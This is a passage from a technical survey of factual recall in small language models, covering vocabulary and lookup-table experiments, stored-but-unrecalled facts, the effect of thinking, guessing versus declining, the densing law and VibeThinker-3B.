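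Kocur's experiments come closest to measuring how table parameters compare with ordinary ones. They use Chorus, a module that gives a transformer large lookup tables for pairs and triples of tokens. Kocur trained models with and without it on Polish text printed before 1918, then asked them 688 factual questions in the spelling of the period. When the tables were about as large as the rest of the model, each table parameter lowered the prediction error as much as 0.14 to 0.31 ordinary parameters would have.

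Larger tables did worse per parameter on the quiz. A model with 16 million ordinary parameters and 340 million in tables, about 356 million in all, answered 12.4% of the questions correctly. A plain model with 349 million parameters answered 23.3%, and one with 47 million answered 12.3%. The 340 million table parameters thus raised recall about as much as 31 million ordinary ones. Scores differed by up to 3 points between training runs of the same model, so this 11-to-1 ratio is approximate. The models were also very small and were trained on little text, and a table row learns nothing until its tokens appear in that text.

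Cheng and colleagues gained more from a similar module, Engram, in a much larger model. From a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters, they removed 17 of the 72 experts available to each layer and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for lookup tables, keeping the total the same. Scores rose from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA, whose questions cover both famous and obscure entities.

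The table parameters therefore contributed about as much to recall as the experts they replaced. Most tokens don't use a given expert, which may be why tables match experts but fall well short of the layers of a dense model. The gains were largest outside recall. The score on a collection of hard reasoning tasks rose by 5 points, and the internal representations after layer 5 resembled those after about layer 12 of the original model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the lookups spare the early layers from assembling names and set phrases, leaving more layers for reasoning.

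Li's scores for real models give mixed evidence on whether parameters in the embedding table add to stored knowledge. Gemma 3 270M scores about what its full size predicts, although most of its parameters are in the table. Gemma 3 1B, with about 30% of its parameters there, scores nearly 4 points below what its full size predicts, close to the score expected if the table is left out. Both results are well within the normal variation between models.

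### Experiments that vary the vocabulary

Tao and colleagues looked for the vocabulary size that gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. They trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary, using vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. As the vocabulary grew, prediction error fell at first because the same text took fewer tokens. It then rose when additional tokens hardly shortened the text and the embeddings of rare tokens got too little training.

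From these runs they predicted that a 3B model does best with a vocabulary of 37,000 to 43,000 tokens, and that the number of vocabulary parameters should grow roughly as the 0.83 power of the number of other parameters. They tested the predicted vocabulary size on models with 2.87 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens raised the average score on seven multiple-choice tests from 50.3% to 51.6%. The best-known gain, from 29.1% to 32.0% on school science questions, is only about twice the error margin on each score.

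Current 3B models have vocabularies three times as large as Tao and colleagues recommend, but they also train on far more text. The test models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, compared with 13,000 for LFM3-1.7B. For a model with 302 million parameters outside the vocabulary, the best vocabulary size rose from 10,000 tokens when text was scarce to 24,000 when it was plentiful, so the best size for a modern 3B model is probably higher than the recommended 43,000. None of the seven tests requires a model to recall a fact without a list of answers to choose from.

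Takase and colleagues ran such a test on models that each have 680 million parameters in their layers and were trained on a trillion tokens. They evaluated the Japanese models on JAQKET, a set of short factual questions without answer choices, and the English models on six multiple-choice tests of common sense.

| Tokens in the vocabulary | Total parameters | JAQKET score | English average |
|---|---|---|---|
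| 5,000 | 0.69 billion | 12.5 | 47.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 billion | 23.3 | 48.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.76 billion | 29.2 | 48.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 billion | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| 500,000 | 1.45 billion | 38.9 | 50.3 |

As vocabulary size increased, recall in Japanese tripled, while English scores barely moved. Part of the increase came from seeing each fact more often, because a trillion training tokens covers the Japanese text about once with the smallest vocabulary and twice with the largest. But when every model made exactly one pass, the JAQKET score still rose from 14.4 to 34.1. The biggest jump came when the vocabulary grew from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which added almost no parameters. Japanese uses thousands of different characters, and a very small vocabulary has to split many ordinary words, including the answers. An English model with 32,000 tokens doesn't have this problem, so the Japanese result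 is weak evidence about it.

The model in the last row is twice the size of the one in the first, so Takase and colleagues added a control. They gave the 5,000-token model much longer embedding rows, which brought it to 880 million parameters, slightly more than the 840 million of the 100,000-token model. The enlarged model scored 15.8 on JAQKET, against 34.9 for the 100,000-token model.

This comes closest to testing recall at a fixed total size, but it is not a fair test. A matrix shrinks the longer rows back to the model's width of 1,536, so the layers receive nothing that the original short rows could not have supplied. The extra 190 million parameters therefore had almost no way to store more knowledge. Using them for additional layers would have shown what a large vocabulary displaces.

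Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) examined 159 models in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*. Fourteen of them share the same layers and training text but have vocabularies from 259 to about 250,000 tokens, and this difference alone raises their size from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion parameters. After correction for multiple tests, larger vocabularies were associated with better average scores in only one of the five languages tested, Italian. The three models with about 256,000 tokens were spread across the ranking. Adding a billion parameters to the layers instead would very likely have helped more.

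Lopardo and colleagues found that eight English models from another family, with 350 million parameters, improved steadily as the embedding table grew from 17 million to 201 million parameters. Across all their models, however, they found no robust effect, though their averages mix factual questions with tests of grammar and common sense. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports training Llama 3.2 1B from scratch with Arabic vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The larger vocabularies encoded text in fewer tokens but did not reliably raise accuracy.

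Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, enlarged only the input vocabulary. Their models still predict one of about 100,000 ordinary tokens, but they read each token together with the one or two before it, using up to 12.8 million extra rows in the input embedding table. A model with 400 million parameters, not counting these rows, matched the training error of a plain model with 1 billion. In one mixture-of-experts model in the paper, the rows added 13.1 billion parameters, ten times as many as the rest of the model, and raised multiple-choice test scores by 1.4 points.

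In an experiment on an artificial language, predicting larger units helped a model with 85 million parameters but hurt one with 2.4 million, while reading larger units helped both. This is a reason to keep a small model's output vocabulary small, even if its input vocabulary is large. A small model that shares one embedding table between input and output can't do this, because it has to score every token it can read as a possible output.

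Nobody seems to have settled the question for facts by training models of the same total size with different vocabularies, making up the difference in the layers, and testing their closed-book recall. Li's line allows a rough estimate. A 3B model with a width of 3,072 has 2.90 billion parameters left for its layers if its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and 2.19 billion if it has 262,144. If the embedding table stores no facts, the larger vocabulary lowers the predicted score by 0.159 × log₁₀(2.90/2.19), or about 2 points. Models of the same size commonly differ by more than that, so for a 3B model in English the vocabulary matters less than the training text. For a model the size of Gemma 3 270M, the same calculation gives a loss of about 6 points out of a predicted 15.

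### Fluent stories from a child's vocabulary

A developer can also shrink a model's word vocabulary by restricting its training text. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) did this to find out how small a model can be and still write coherent English. Models of around 125 million parameters trained on ordinary web text tend to become incoherent after a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that the breadth of the text was the cause, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to learn grammar and a vast number of facts at the same time.

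"TinyStories" (Eldan and Li, 2023) describes a dataset of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know. Without varied prompts, the models would have written very similar stories, so each request included a verb, a noun and an adjective chosen at random from the list, and often a feature such as a dialogue or a bad ending.

Some of the small models trained on the stories have a width of 256 and fewer than 10 million parameters, and some others have only one layer. GPT-4 graded their endings to about 50 unfinished stories on grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning. The small models wrote several paragraphs of nearly faultless English. In one story, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the ending by a model with 28 million parameters, the soup is too bitter, and Tom apologizes and finds her some bread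 and cheese. In the ending by GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on web text, Tom replies, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter".

Eldan and Li kept only the 10,000 most common tokens from an existing vocabulary of about 50,000. At a width of 256, the full vocabulary would have taken 12.9 million parameters, more than the whole model, while the 10,000-token version takes 2.6 million.

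TinyStories shows that a model needs very few parameters to write fluently and consistently about narrow subject matter. Some simple reasoning also appeared. In a story where Lily's mother refuses her a dog, a model with 33 million parameters wrote that Lily asks her father for a cat, while one with 2.5 million wrote that she asks her mother for a dog again.

The result doesn't measure broad knowledge, because the training text contains almost none. Eldan and Li designed the stories to cover what a small child knows, and by factual knowledge they mean facts of that kind, such as that tired people go to bed. The stories don't include the date a Chinese university opened, for example, and a model of any size can't recall a date it has never seen. Eldan and Li also didn't measure how many such facts a model could learn before its stories got worse. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 million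 parameters could hold about 400,000 facts of 50 bits each, but teaching it those facts would bring back the names, places and rare words that Eldan and Li had removed to make the stories easy to learn.

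## Facts that are stored but not recalled, and wrong guesses

When a 3B model gives the wrong founding year for Hunan Normal University, it may never have stored 1938, or it may have stored the year in a form it can't recall from that question. Li's test scores both cases as zero, but they need different fixes. A model that never stored the fact needs more parameters or more exposures to it, whereas one that stored it might recall it with another prompt or more computation before answering. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models had the second problem. They could recite a biography but answer almost no questions about it.

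### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test that separates the two failures in ordinary models. The team, mostly at Google Research, started from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages because developers are very likely to train on Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out details that were hard to guess and wrote questions about them. After checks against web search and some manual checks, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

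Two of the ten questions test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact in its parameters. One gives the model the original paragraph, cut off just before the fact. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the paragraph describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the band in Glasgow, and breaks off at "along with bassist". A model that continues with "Bobby Paterson" has evidently stored the name. The other question gives the same paragraph but then asks directly for the bassist's name, because a chat model may continue a text in some other sensible way.

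Four more questions, asked without the paragraph, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask the reverse, which band Bobby Paterson formed with members of Friends Again. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times. A question's grade g is the number of correct replies divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out replies that are only partly right or do not answer. The definitions are then

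$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5$$

where E holds the two encoding questions and Q the four knowledge questions. Success on either encoding question is enough, while knowing requires success on all four of the others. Some of the distance between encoding and knowing is therefore built into the test.

Calderon and colleagues asked the knowledge questions with and without thinking, which here means letting the model write intermediate text before it answers. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not reason its way to the answer. Every fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models.

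| Profile | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded and not known | 85.2 | 56.7 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 13.0 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Encoded, known without thinking | 0.9 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
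| Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The values in the last row are small in every column. The row covers answers that a model worked out from other facts or guessed, and perhaps some stored facts that the encoding questions missed.

### Small models mostly lack the fact

Recall is the bottleneck for factual accuracy in the largest models, as the paper's subtitle says. Gemini 3 Pro has stored about 87% of the facts it cannot produce, and GPT-5 about 75%. In Gemma 3 12B, facts that were never stored and facts that are stored but not recalled are about equally common. Facts that were never stored make up two-thirds of what Gemma 3 4B fails to produce and 87% of what Gemma 3 1B does. Going by the logarithm of size, a 3B model of the same family would probably lack a little over 60% of these facts.

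Rare facts show the same split. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most-viewed. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls only 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. In Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B, the gap between rare and popular facts is no larger for recall than for storage. Small models often never stored the rare facts, which fits what Li and others found about exposure.

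Small models also fail to recall most of the facts they store. Gemma 3 4B encodes 43% of the facts but can recall only 10% without thinking, or about a quarter of what it stores. That share rises steadily with model size, from 6% for the 1B model to 47% for the 27B and 74% for Gemini 3 Pro. Calderon and colleagues write that scaling up the Gemma family does not necessarily improve access, because facts that are stored but not recalled grow from 13% of the total in the 1B model to about 32% in the 27B. But the 27B model also stores five times as many facts.

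One plausible reason is that a model can store some facts more weakly than others. A small model may store a fact so weakly that it needs a hundred words of the original article to produce it. If so, many of the facts that Gemma 3 4B has encoded are only partly learned.

The small-model figures come from a single model family and depend somewhat on how partial answers are graded. Across three grading methods, the share of facts not encoded ranges from 51.5% to 56.7% for Gemma 3 4B and from 78% to 85% for the 1B model. The finding that large models store nearly all facts also covers only details from the openings of Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 scores 44% and 17% on Li's two most obscure tiers, so it can't produce many of those facts, though Li's test can't show whether it stored them.

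### Hidden knowledge

Calderon and colleagues judge storage from a model's replies. A different method looks at its internal numbers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows the answer to a question by how reliably some score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(a) > S(w)\big]$$

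A is the set of correct answers, including different wordings, W is a set of plausible wrong ones, and S is the score. The bracket is 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. With two correct wordings and ten wrong answers there are 20 pairs, and if the correct answer scores higher in 15 of them, K is 0.75.

The researchers calculated K with two kinds of score. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a simple classifier, trained on about 2,000 other questions, that uses the model's internal activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every external score.

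All three models the researchers tested stored some facts that they failed to recall. Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the internal score was on average 40% higher than the external score, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong. When they added the correct answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above all the wrong ones in 9% of questions, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

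Recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, though. The classifier only had to score the right author above the wrong ones the model had generated, not above every possible author. Calderon and colleagues saw a similar difference. Most of their models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the name themselves, but reversing a multiple-choice question made it little or no harder.

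Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Letting the classifier pick from the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% relative to the model's usual answer. A further 40% gain was possible in principle, but the model never generated the answers needed to achieve it. Sampling 1,000 answers per question is also impractical on a phone. The study doesn't give a figure for a 3B model, because the models it tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the results for two of nearly the same size differed by a factor of four.

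### Thinking before answering

Thinking before answering also helps a model recall facts that it can't derive, such as the year a university opened. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with thinking switched on and off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this figure for all three models they tried, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA Verified. Questions labelled as needing several steps gained no more than simple ones, so the benefit did not come mainly from breaking problems down.

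Some of the benefit comes from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Single-try accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of questions built from simple templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so thinking mode alone doesn't explain the gain. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. On SimpleQA Verified, the gain peaked at around 2,000 filler tokens and then shrank, and it never matched the gain from real thinking.

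The content of the thinking accounts for most of the rest. When a model thinks about a factual question, it tends to list candidates and mention related facts, which can lead it to the answer. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each stretch of thinking, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the list to the same model with thinking off. This recovered most of the improvement. But the model supplies these facts itself, so they can be wrong. The researchers checked each fact using a model with web search and found that a wrong one made a wrong final answer substantially more likely.

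Thinking helps models recall stored facts far more often than it makes up for missing ones. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that it recovers 40% to 65% of facts that are encoded but not directly known, and fewer than 20% of facts that are not encoded. On Li's test, thinking raised the score by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, about the gain the line predicts for a model 40% larger. Twelve pairs did not improve, and the changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. Li attributes most of the losses to models that decline to answer more often when they think. The gains were largest on tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared on tier 7.

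There is little evidence that small models gain. The smallest model in *Thinking to Recall* has 32 billion parameters, about ten times as many as a 3B model, though the weaker models in that paper did gain more. Li's smallest pair with a published size is Tencent's Hunyuan A13B, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters in total, which went from 33.1% to 36.8%.

The only direct measurements below about 4 billion parameters are Calderon and colleagues' results for Gemma 3, which show little gain from reasoning. Google did not train these models to think, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. That recovered 11% of the facts Gemma 3 4B had stored but could not recall directly, and 4% for the 1B model. With this prompting, the 4B, 12B and 27B models were more often right at least once in eight tries but less often right nearly every time, so much of the small gain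 seems to come from more varied guesses.

Training could improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default. Telling them to think step by step helps them with trivia, though they don't need that instruction for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to factual questions also improved their recall. If such training let Gemma 3 4B recover stored facts at the rate of the large models, the share of facts it knows would rise from 10% to between 23% and 32%, and it would still lack the 57% it never stored. This estimate is optimistic, because a small model's facts are probably stored more weakly and it is more likely to invent some of the related facts that are meant to help it recall the answer.

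### Wrong guesses and refusals

When a model doesn't know an answer, it can say so or give a plausible wrong one. Li measured how often models give a wrong answer, rather than decline, on the questions they miss in tiers 5 to 7. The rate is 89% to 97% for the smaller Gemma models and averages 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. For OpenAI's models, it is 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but 3% to 4% for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, the small models of the next generation. Such a large difference within one company suggests that guessing depends more on post-training than on size.

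Models guess at founding years more than at most other facts, since any four-digit number looks like a possible answer. They gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of Li's year questions, compared with fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

Because Li's test has no penalty for wrong answers, guessing makes small models look better informed than they are. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B have nearly the same overall score, 32.0% and 31.8%, but on tiers 1 to 4 Llama averages 55% and Gemma 49%. Gemma makes up the difference on the three hardest tiers, where it scores 10%, 7% and 12% and Llama scores 2%, 0% and 0%. Gemma's correct answers on these tiers are mostly lucky guesses, as are those of other small models. They add about 4 points to its overall score, as much as the line predicts for an 80% increase in size.

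Deducting points for wrong answers reveals guessing. Li's first scoring rule did this but raised negative scores to zero, and when Benjamin and Lawrence removed that floor, the smallest models scored far below zero. Li has since tried several penalties. Deducting a quarter of a point, with no floor, made the relationship between size and score slightly tighter (R² rose from 0.910 to 0.931), but deducting a full point lowered R² to 0.830. Li kept the version with no penalty because it leaves nothing to tune.

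Guessing does more harm to a user, who has no answer key. Gemma 3 4B answers 26% of tier 3 questions correctly. If it guesses on them as freely as it does on harder questions, about seven in ten of the answers it gives are wrong, and the wrong answers read just like the correct ones.

Refusals distort scores in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 51.1% on Li's test, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6%. But on tier 5, the newer model declines 85% of the questions and the older one declines 15%. Li thinks most of the difference comes from caution rather than lost knowledge, though a test can't prove this from refusals alone.

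### Whether a small model should learn to decline

The scoring rule determines how much guessing pays. If a correct answer earns one point, a refusal nothing, and a wrong answer costs c points, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving only when

$$p - c\,(1 - p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess, but if an error loses a full point, it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. A wrong date can harm someone who would act on it, so the penalty c that fits their situation is high. A developer who trains a model to do well on tests without a penalty therefore trains it to guess when that person would be better off with no answer.

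Training a model to decline questions adds no facts, so it can't raise a small model's recall, and it lowers the model's score under Li's method. It can remove most of the wrong answers, as it does in GPT-5 nano, which scores like a model with about 23 billion parameters. MiniCPM5-1B, with 1 billion parameters, almost never gives a wrong answer in Artificial Analysis' test, so small size alone doesn't prevent a model from learning to decline.

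Declining only when a fact is missing is harder than declining often. A model that declines nearly every question also makes few errors, but its error rate doesn't measure how many correct answers it withheld. To decline selectively, a model needs some internal signal that distinguishes stored facts from missing ones. The classifier in *Inside-Out* found such a signal in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, stronger in some than in others. None of these studies trained a model below 4 billion parameters to decline and then counted the correct answers it lost, so the loss at that size is unknown. Gemma 3 4B is wrong so often outside the best-known facts that even a crude habit of declining there would prevent more wrong answers than correct ones.

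## Reasoning skill without broad knowledge

Small models have improved much faster at reasoning than at recalling facts. VibeThinker-3B, from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, solves competition math problems about as well as models with hundreds of billions of parameters. On Li's test, other models of its size miss most facts beyond the well-known ones. Li and the VibeThinker team both attribute the difference to the fact that reasoning can be compressed into a small model, while factual knowledge cannot.

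### Why a procedure takes less room than a list

Reasoning reuses a few procedures across many problems. For example, there are about 40 million pairs of four-digit numbers to multiply, and each product takes up to 27 bits. A table of the products would need about a billion bits, a sixth of what a 3B model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. A program for long multiplication takes a few thousand bits, produces every entry in the table and also works for hundred-digit numbers.

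No short program can generate the founding years of universities. Storing the years for 10,000 universities takes about 90,000 bits, and another 10,000 universities take 90,000 more.

Li divides a model's parameters into three parts:

$$N = N_{\text{fact}} + N_{\text{proc}} + N_{\text{ling}}$$

N_fact is the share of a model's parameters that stores facts, N_proc the share for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and N_ling the share for grammar and vocabulary. Better training can reduce N_proc and N_ling, because a model can carry out the same procedure with more or fewer parameters. It cannot reduce N_fact below what the information content of the facts requires.

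Reasoning and factual knowledge are not fully separate in practice, since reasoning also uses memorized theorems, formulas and programming commands. But these are fairly few, and textbooks repeat them constantly, so even a small model can learn them. The argument implies only that the number of parameters needed for good reasoning does not have to grow with every new problem. The minimum number has to be found by experiment.

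### The densing law

The best-known measure of how fast small models improve is the densing law, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, based on a quantity they call capability density:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

A model's density is N̂/N, where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 3B model that scores like a 6B reference model has a density of 2.

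Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters and fitted curves that predict test scores from size. They then calculated the density of 29 open base models on two programming tests, a mathematics test, a test of difficult logic puzzles, and MMLU, a general exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning. The highest density at any given date doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, has 35% as many parameters as Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, but matched or beat it.

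The usual doubling time of 3.5 months comes from the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which covers 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. At this rate, density grows about elevenfold in a year. If the law applied to facts, a 3B model released a year after Qwen 3 32B would recall about as much as the larger model.

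The law has weaknesses even as a description of reasoning. The reference models are all below 1 billion parameters, so the effective size of anything larger is an extrapolation. The calculation also assumes that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. A small model trained on 22 trillion tokens, such as LFM3-1.7B, will look denser partly because it had more training. Benjamin and Lawrence similarly ask whether the law simply reflects developers spending more and more computation on small models. They also suspect that the paper overstates its statistical significance. The team behind the law also makes the MiniCPM models, so it has an interest in the trend.

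Small models have still become much better at these tests, though the exact doubling time is less certain.

### Whether facts follow the same trend

Li's finding that factual recall at a given size has barely improved since 2023 comes from a regression on 100 open models:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 \times \text{months}$$

Here β₁ is the effect of size and β₂ is the gain per month at a fixed size. When the fit leaves out the date, β₁ is 0.149, so doubling a model's parameters adds about 4.5 points. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, a model of fixed size would gain those 4.5 points every 3.5 months, which Li calculates as 1.29 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. Over the 32 months between the oldest and newest models, the law predicts a gain of about 42 points, but the measured gain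 was about 4.

Li then ran the same kind of regression on four other tests, using developers' published scores. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Models | Share of score variation explained by size (R²) | Gain per month at fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test (IKP) | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
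| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 |

The gain on IKP is slightly lower here because this regression uses 93 models instead of 100. On GPQA Diamond, a model of fixed size gained about 24 points in a year. MMLU and MMLU-Pro fall in between, as expected from exams that mix knowledge with reasoning, though they also differ in how close the best models are to a perfect score.

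The evidence that facts do not follow the densing law is strong. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the regression on Li's earlier data several times, allowing for differences between developers and between model families, leaving out thinking models, and dropping the reference models that define the tiers. In every version, the monthly gain stayed within 0.4 points of zero, while the law predicted nearly 1.2.

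The densing law describes the best model at each date, whereas Li's regression describes the typical one, but even the best small models are far below the law's predicted trend for facts. Ministral 3B, one of the strongest for its size, recalls as much as a typical 6B model, so its density for facts is about 2. If the law had held for facts over Li's 32 months, the highest density would have risen about 600-fold.

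The evidence that factual recall has not improved at all is weaker. At the upper end of Li's interval, 0.33 points a month, a model would match one twice its size from about 14 months earlier. Small models could therefore still be gaining facts at a quarter of the speed the law describes.

The result also depends heavily on one test. SimpleQA scores support it, but most of the ten models with published scores are large. Li also fits a single monthly gain to models of all sizes, so the regression could miss an improvement limited to models under 4 billion parameters. The large gain on GPQA Diamond also comes mainly from larger models, and some of it may reflect training on similar questions.

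Benjamin and Lawrence also object to Li's statement that the result "falsifies" the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of obscure facts. They take the result to show only that, for a given number of parameters, open models have not become better at recalling rare facts.

Under Li's three-part division, if better training lets a model reason with fewer parameters, the parameters saved could hold more facts, and recall at a fixed size should rise slowly. The measured gain is too small to show this clearly. Perhaps reasoning and grammar never took up much of the model, or developers have used the freed parameters for other skills. Li's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

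### VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B shows how much reasoning a model with 3 billion parameters can do. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*VibeThinker-3B*, 2026) built it only by post-training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a dense base model from Alibaba's programming series.

The model first trained on worked solutions. Xu and colleagues took problems with reliable answers, rewrote them into many new ones, and had stronger models solve each one several times. They kept several different correct solutions so that the small model would learn more than one approach, and removed text that overlapped with the planned tests. After five passes over this material, the model made two more over a harder subset, which included only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the team's earlier 1.5B model got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

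Reinforcement learning followed, on mathematics, then programming, then science. The model attempted each problem several times, and an automatic check compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code. Problems counted according to the weight

$$w(q) = e^{-\gamma D(p(q)\,\|\,0.5)}$$

where p(q) is the share of attempts at problem q that succeeded, D measures how far that share is from one half, and γ sets how steeply the weight falls. A problem that the model solves about half the time has the most influence. One that it always or never solves has little, because its attempts give no useful contrast between good and bad solutions. During the mathematics stage, the team also began to favor shorter correct solutions.

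Xu and colleagues then collected correct solutions from the mathematics, programming and science versions and trained a single model on them. A last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow detailed instructions.

This kind of practice suits reasoning much better than facts. A program can check a founding year as easily as the answer to an equation, but a model that has never seen the year cannot work it out, so only a lucky guess would earn a reward.

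The table compares VibeThinker-3B with two other small models and two very large ones, using the scores Xu and colleagues report. AIME, HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench test competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench and OJBench test programming.

| Test | SmolLM3 (3B) | Qwen3.5-4B | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Kimi K2.5 (1,000B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 41.0 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
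| HMMT 2025 | 26.0 | 73.8 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 28.7 | 48.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1 | 62.0 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| OJBench | 5.2 | 23.5 | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.7 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 |

VibeThinker-3B and SmolLM3 have about the same number of parameters, but their AIME 2026 scores differ by 53 points. On Li's factual test, models of similar size usually score within about 8 points of the trend line. Training therefore affects a small model's mathematics far more than its factual recall.

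To check that VibeThinker-3B had not seen the test problems before, Xu and colleagues also ran it on eight LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026. Training had finished by then, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. The model had four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of its 128 programs passed every hidden test. GPT-5.2 passed 122, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128. Small differences between models mean little with only 32 problems, but the result makes it unlikely that VibeThinker-3B had just memorized solutions.

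Its predecessor, VibeThinker-1.5B, had already beaten the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 on AIME 2025 and cost less than $8,000 to develop, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025).

### What VibeThinker shows about knowledge

Xu and colleagues explain their results with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that reasoning with checkable answers is "parameter-dense", meaning it compresses into a small, reusable core of skills such as searching for a solution, checking conditions and correcting errors. General knowledge is "parameter-expansive", because the model has to cover a very large number of separate facts and concepts.

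Their evidence for the knowledge half is the GPQA Diamond score, where VibeThinker-3B is 12 points behind DeepSeek V3.2 and 17 behind Kimi K2.5. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics results. Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4.7 billion parameters, scores 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B and beats the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, which scores 75.0. A model not much larger than 3B can therefore do well on this test, and some of VibeThinker's gap probably comes from its programming-oriented base model and its training on mathematics and code.

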